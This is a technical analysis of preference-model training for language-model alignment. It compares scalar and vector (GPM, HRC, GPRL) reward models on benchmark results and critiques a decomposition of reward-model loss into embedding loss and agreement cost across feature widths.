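The table gives the results after three rounds. LC is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Arena-Hard is the win rate against an early GPT-4 on 500 difficult prompts. "Gemma" and "Llama" refer to the base of the preference model, not of the policy.

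| Preference model | LC, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Gemma | MT-Bench, Gemma | LC, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama | MT-Bench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 33.13 | 29.9 | 8.07 | 33.13 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| Bradley-Terry | 40.08 | 40.9 | 8.08 | 40.56 | 43.7 | 7.99 |
| GPM | 40.25 | 42.1 | 7.70 | 41.14 | 41.2 | 7.55 |
| HRC, fixed weights | 43.00 | 43.6 | 8.11 | 40.62 | 44.6 | 8.21 |
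| HRC with schedule | 44.75 | 46.8 | 8.24 | 41.90 | 44.7 | 7.86 |

GPM no longer scores below Bradley-Terry on the length-controlled rate, and its responses are only 6 and 2 per cent longer. Using vectors therefore does not necessarily cause the length problem seen in the earlier experiments. But GPM still has the lowest MT-Bench scores, below those of the untrained policy.

HRC does best on all three benchmarks when the preference model is built on Gemma. Results with Llama are mixed. The scheduled version leads GPM by 0.76 points on the length-controlled win rate, less than half the standard error of about 1.7 points for a single win rate on 805 instructions. Two other judge models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, also rank the scheduled version above GPM and GPM above Bradley-Terry. But all three judged the same responses to the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't reduce the sampling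 error.

The schedule also gives the vector term very little weight. With λ = 1, its weight is zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the reward's weight falls from 2 to 1.58. The first round therefore uses only a scalar reward. The paper's tests of other values of λ, using the Llama preference model, indicate how much the vector term contributes:

| λ | Weight of the reward, rounds 1 to 3 | Weight of the vector term, rounds 1 to 3 | LC win rate |
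|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27 |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62 |
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90 |
| 2 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15 |

With λ = 2, the vector term has a negative weight in every round, so the policy learns to go against it. Yet the length-controlled win rate is only 0.47 points lower than with equal weights, so the direction of the vector term made hardly any difference to it in this experiment.

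With λ = −2, the reward has a negative weight, yet the policy still improves from 33.13 to 37.27. A vector term that contained only cycles couldn't have made up for the reversed reward, so the vector term must contain much of the overall ranking, as the non-zero average of HRC's vectors also suggested.

The sweep has no run that uses HRC's scalar reward alone in all three rounds. If such a run matched the schedule's 41.90, the policy would not need the vector term.

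### Giving each block its own say

In May 2026, Umer and colleagues published General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), which keeps GPM's blocks separate for longer during training instead of adding them up immediately. Their GPM has three blocks, or six coordinates.

GPRL builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to a prompt, scores them, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely each response becomes. For every prompt, GPRL does the following:

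1. Sample eight responses and compute their vectors with a frozen GPM.
2. In each block, average each response's score against the other seven.
3. Standardise these averages within the block, so that every block has the same spread.
4. Multiply each block's result by GPM's scale for the prompt and add up the blocks to get the advantage.

A controller also tracks how much each block contributes to the variation between responses. If one block's share rises too far above its initial level, the controller reduces that block's weight and keeps the policy closer to its starting point. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a single feature, such as length.

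Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained using GPRL with an 8B GPM reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.92 per cent using GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward. Its raw win rate was 48.33 per cent, against 40.51 for GRPO, and its responses were 15 per cent shorter. With 2B reward models, the length-controlled rates were 51.08 per cent for GPRL and 39.87 for GRPO. GRPO is the fairest baseline because Umer and colleagues trained it under the same conditions, but took their SPPO and GPO figures from those published by Zhang and colleagues.

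The gain is much larger than any in the earlier experiments, and it depends on the number of blocks. With the 8B GPM, the length-controlled rate is 44.21 for one block, 51.86 for two, 56.51 for three, 56.18 for four and 55.74 for six. Umer and colleagues attribute the plateau to the Skywork data, which they think reflects only a few aspects of quality.

Better predictions of preferences probably don't explain this gain. On the same Skywork collection, going from two coordinates to six raised GPM's RewardBench score on Llama by only half a point. The same change in GPRL raised the length-controlled rate by 12 points. The way training uses the blocks must matter more, and the ablations allow a partial breakdown:

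| Blocks | Standardisation | Controller | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one block only | on | 44.21 |
| 3 | shared by all blocks | on | 52.34 |
| 3 | separate for each block | off | 52.84 |
| 3 | separate for each block | on | 56.51 |

The version with shared standardisation is close to ordinary GRPO on GPM's total score. Within each block, the average scores of the eight responses add up to zero, so the shared mean is zero, and the shared standard deviation divides every block by the same number. The result is GPM's usual average preference score on a different scale. This version still beats the one-block version by eight points, but the controller was on and could change the balance between the three blocks. A run with three blocks, shared standardisation and no controller would show how much of the gain comes from the extra dimensions alone.

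Separate standardisation also changes what the policy optimises. Suppose two blocks have the same scale, but the responses' average scores vary ten times as much in the first as in the second. GPM's preferences then depend mostly on the first block, while GPRL gives both equal weight. Equal weighting can protect against exploiting one block, but can also amplify a block that contains mostly noise.

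None of this requires preferences to be cyclic. A developer could train three scalar rewards on different aspects of quality, standardise each within the group and add them up. Comparing GPRL with such a model would show whether GPRL needs GPM's vectors or only several separate signals.

The blocks may not correspond to aspects of quality. Umer and colleagues describe theirs as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. If two blocks have the same scale for every prompt, however, we can mix their coordinates in many ways without changing any preference score. The mixing would still change GPRL's advantages, because GPRL standardises each block separately. Individual blocks can have a fixed meaning only if their scales differ.

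GPRL also leads on the other benchmarks. On MT-Bench it scores 8.33, compared with 7.69 for GRPO with Bradley-Terry. On a newer version of Arena-Hard, its win rate is 1.3 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent, a difference of two or three of the 500 prompts.

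## Choosing the feature width when the reward must stay scalar

Many systems keep a scalar reward because the rest of the training code expects one number per response. The developer can still choose the feature width, which affects how finely the reward head can tell responses apart. Dong and colleagues argue that wider features capture more of what annotators care about but also expose more cycles, which a scalar reward can't fit, so an intermediate width is often best. Their split of the loss is exact and useful, but it doesn't imply that an intermediate width is best, and the minimum in their experiments probably comes from how they obtained the rewards.

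### Embedding loss and agreement cost

If two responses have the same features, the head must give them the same reward. Dong and colleagues therefore compare the true win probability $p$ with a merged one, $\tilde p_\phi$. This is the average of $p$ over all the pairs that the features $\phi$ can't distinguish from the pair in question. The excess loss is the loss above the lowest that any predictor could reach. For any reward computed from the features, it splits into two parts:

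$$L(r) - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss measures what is lost when the features discard distinctions. The agreement cost measures how far the reward is from fitting the merged probabilities. No scalar reward can bring it to zero if the merged preference scores have a non-zero cycle sum. A poorly fitted reward also raises it, even when there is no conflict to reconcile.

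This analysis lets the head be any function of the features, so a single real-valued feature could separate any finite set of responses. The experiments use binary features, and d bits can separate at most $2^d$ groups. In practice, a reward model passes thousands of real-valued features to its head, and two responses rarely share all of them, so its embedding loss in this sense is close to zero. Width matters mainly because a linear head can only form weighted sums of the features.

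### The two-thirds cycle with one bit or two

Dong and colleagues illustrate the split with the two-thirds cycle. A one-bit feature has to merge two of the three responses, say A and B. C beats A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, so it beats the merged pair with probability 1/2. The merged probability between A and B is also 1/2, because they have the same feature value. Equal rewards fit these merged probabilities exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison.

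A second bit separates all three responses, which brings the embedding loss to zero, but the scalar reward must now fit the full cycle. Equal rewards are still best, so the agreement loss rises from zero to 0.057 nats and the total loss is unchanged.

### Why the best loss cannot rise with width

Suppose the wider features include the narrower ones, as when a developer adds bits to a code. The head can ignore the new bits, so every reward available before is still available:

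$$\min_g L(g \circ \phi_{d+1}) \le \min_g L(g \circ \phi_d).$$

The same holds for a linear head, which can give the new features a weight of zero. If we keep the old reward, splitting the merged groups lowers the embedding loss and raises the agreement loss by the same amount. Refitting the reward can then only help.

The table shows this for four responses. A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time, and D beats each of them 90 per cent of the time. All six pairs are equally common, and the figures are excess losses in nats.

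| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost of the best reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.212 | 0 | 0.212 |
| One bit, D apart from the rest | 0.028 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Two bits, all four apart | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The agreement cost doesn't always grow with width, as the paper's abstract suggests it does, because narrow features can create cycles as well as hide them. A set of dice from *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) provides an example. The first die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7, each on two faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Suppose the nine numbers are the rewards of nine responses, spaced widely enough that the better response nearly always wins, and the features identify only which die a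 response belongs to. The merged preferences then form a cycle, so the agreement cost is above zero. Features that distinguish all nine responses reduce it to zero.

None of this applies when the features aren't nested. Two separately trained language models learn different features, and the one with more features can be worse.

### What the lower bounds imply

Dong and colleagues bound the agreement cost from below using cycle sums. Draw three responses at random and let $C_\phi$ be the cycle sum of their merged preference scores. Then

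$$\text{agreement cost} \ge \frac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\, C_\phi^2\big],$$

where κ is a weight of at most 1/4 that shrinks when one of the three comparisons is lopsided. The cost is therefore high if large cycle sums are common among responses that the features can tell apart.

A second bound brings in the width. Let $e$ be the mean squared difference between the true and merged win probabilities, which can't rise as nested features get wider. Let $P$ be the share of triples, weighted by κ, that form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability at least 1/2 + 2δ. Then

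$$L(r) - L^* \ge 2e + \frac{\ell^2}{2}\Big(P - \frac{3e}{\delta^2}\Big), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{1/2+\delta}{1/2-\delta}.$$

The bound never falls as the features get wider, even though its first term falls and its second rises. This is because ℓ is always at least 4δ, so the combined coefficient of $e$ is −22 or lower. A further version of the bound has the same shape. It assumes that similar texts have similar value to each annotator, and replaces $e$ with a limit based on how different two merged responses can be.

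An appendix adds an upper bound. The two-thirds cycle shows how loosely all these bounds constrain the loss. Dong and colleagues draw the two responses in each pair independently, so a third of the pairs contain the same response twice and add nothing to the loss. This reduces it from 0.057 to 0.038.

| | One bit | Two bits |
|---|---|---|
| True excess loss of the best reward | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Lower bound from 2e and the cycles visible in the features | 0.037 | 0.012 |
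| Lower bound from the true cycles | −0.41 | 0.003 |
| Upper bound | 0.074 | 0.040 |

One lower bound falls with the second bit and the other rises, while the loss itself stays the same.

### A restriction that can create a minimum

The lower bounds apply only to the rewards that Dong and colleagues allow at each width. For every pair, the predicted win probability and the merged probability must both lie between η and 1 − η, where η depends on the pair and the features. The proof needs a limit like this because the loss curve flattens as predictions become extreme.

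The limit can exclude a reward at a larger width that it allowed at a smaller one. Suppose η is as high as the proof permits, so that a reward can never predict a more lopsided result than the merged probability. Take the earlier example in which A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent and A beats C 60 per cent. The excess losses are:

| Features | Best reward | Best admissible reward |
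|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| One bit, A apart from B and C | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Two bits, all three apart | 0.061 | 0.091 |

With one bit, A's merged win rate against B and C is 70 per cent, which allows a reward gap of 0.85. With two bits, A's 60 per cent win rate against C limits the gap between A and C to 0.41, but the best fit has a gap of 1.15. One bit looks better than two only because of this restriction. Developers don't impose it when they train a reward model, and the reward in the upper bound doesn't have to satisfy it either.

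### Where the minimum in the experiments comes from

The synthetic experiment uses one prompt, a finite set of items and several types of annotator. Each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with utilities made up of a ranking, a cyclic component that varies between types, and noise. The features are the first d bits of a random binary code, so they are nested by construction. For real data, Dong and colleagues use three datasets:

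- Jester, a collection of joke ratings. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) describes it as ratings from −10 to +10 by 24,983 users, each of whom rated between 36 and 100 of the 100 jokes.
- Sushi, in which people rank types of sushi.
- MT-Bench, with its human judgements of chatbot answers.

The paper encodes each item's text with two pretrained sentence encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, but reports MT-Bench results only for the first. In every experiment, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as the width grows. The paper reports that their sum "often" has a minimum at an intermediate width and "may" have one on MT-Bench. It plots the results but doesn't state where the minima fall or how deep they are, so a developer can't take a recommended width from it.

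Seven bits are enough in principle to give each of 100 jokes its own code. If the bits were random, about 39 pairs of jokes would share a code at seven bits, and about one pair would at 12. An encoder tends to give similar jokes similar codes, so its features need more bits than random ones would. Once every joke has its own code, adding bits can't change either part of the loss.

If the features were nested and the reward were the best one at each width, the total loss could not rise as the width grew. The restriction on admissible rewards is unlikely to have caused the rise, because the description of the fitting procedure doesn't mention it. Overfitting can't explain it either, since the losses for the real datasets are estimated on the full dataset rather than on held-out judgements.

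Incomplete fitting is a more likely cause. Dong and colleagues fit one reward per group of merged items by gradient descent, with a decaying learning rate that starts at 0.05. They don't give the number of steps. If the loss is an average over pairs, the same prediction error moves the reward of a single joke about 25 times less per step than the reward of a group of 50 jokes. A model with wider features would then be further from its best fit when training stops, and the shortfall would count as lost agreement. One could check this by starting the wider model from the narrower model's rewards, giving every item the reward of its old group. With small enough steps, the wider model's loss then can't end up higher than the narrower model's.

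The experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO) have a more obvious problem, which is that they never fit a new reward to the wider features. DPO trains the policy on pairwise judgements without a separate reward model. A response's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the original policy. Dong and colleagues keep both policies fixed at every width and average the implicit rewards within each group. Suppose two responses are tied but their implicit rewards differ by 2. Putting them in separate groups gives an excess loss of 0.43 nats, while putting them in the same group gives zero. A narrow width can therefore look better just because it averages out the policy's errors.

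The lower bound for DPO is also wrong, with 8e where the original has 2e. If one of two equally long responses wins 60 per cent of the time, merging them raises the loss by 0.020 nats per comparison, but 8e puts the lower bound at 0.08.

Dong and colleagues also study training the features and the reward together while the policy shifts towards responses with higher rewards. They prove that this process is not guaranteed to lower the embedding error or reduce the number of cycles, and that if it settles, every response the policy still produces has the same reward. Over ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss rose.

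### Agreement cost without cycles

A rising agreement cost on Jester or Sushi is weak evidence of cycles, because it also rises when margins don't add up.

The Sushi dataset has two versions. In the first, 5,000 people rank the same ten types of sushi, and *Signal Processing on the Permutahedron* (2021) reports that the majority preferences form a complete ranking, from fatty tuna to cucumber roll. In the second, each person ranks ten types out of 100. Dong and colleagues don't specify which version they used. If they used the first, the data contain no majority cycles, and the form of their bound that counts true cycles shows only that the loss in agreement is at least zero.

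The ten-item data still don't fit a scalar reward exactly. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) tests a subset of the Sushi data and finds that all the triples are transitive but only 69.17 per cent satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That percentage matches 83 of the 120 triples that ten items can form. Bradley-Terry can't exactly fit the preference margins in the other 37, though a ranking correctly predicts the preferred item in every pair.

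The evidence for the larger Sushi set is harder to interpret. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that 26.87 per cent of the possible three-item loops are intransitive, counting each triple twice, once in each direction. If every pair has a clear winner, at most 12.9 per cent of such loops among 100 items can be cycles. The reported figure must therefore include ties or use a different denominator when pairs are missing. The data also contain only about five comparisons per pair.

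Duan and colleagues report a rate of intransitivity of 1.77 per cent for Jester, while *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* counts 90 intransitive triples out of 161,700, or 0.06 per cent. The two rates differ widely, but cycles are rare by either measure, so most of the lost agreement on Jester probably comes from the margins.

### Choosing a width in practice

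Narrower features can still predict new judgements better, because they leave less room for overfitting. If each item has its own reward, estimating the rewards increases the loss on new judgements by about k/(2n) nats, where k is the number of free rewards and n is the number of judgements used to fit them. For 100 jokes and 334,000 comparisons, the increase is about 0.0001 nats. MT-Bench has 160 sets of six answers, so 800 free rewards, but only about 3,300 expert votes. The increase there is about 0.12 nats, twice the extra loss from fitting a scalar reward to a two-thirds cycle. The approximation is rough with so few votes per answer, but it shows that the amount of data can matter more than the cycles.

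Narrowing the features can also remove details that have nothing to do with preference. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to keep the information that predicts which response people prefer and filter out the rest. This may make the reward more reliable on new text, whether or not the preferences are cyclic. In both cases, the developer should choose the width by the total loss on held-out prompts. A low agreement cost is no reason to prefer narrow features, because features that merge every response reduce it to zero.

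The split also shows how much a developer could gain by replacing the scalar head with a vector head. No head that compares responses using the same features can go below the embedding loss, so a vector head can remove at most the agreement loss of the best scalar reward. On the two-thirds cycle, a GPM with two coordinates and two-bit features can remove all 0.057 nats of that loss. With the one-bit feature it removes nothing, because A and B must share a vector. Narrowing the features can therefore lower the agreement loss while leaving both scalar and vector models unable to fit the cycle.
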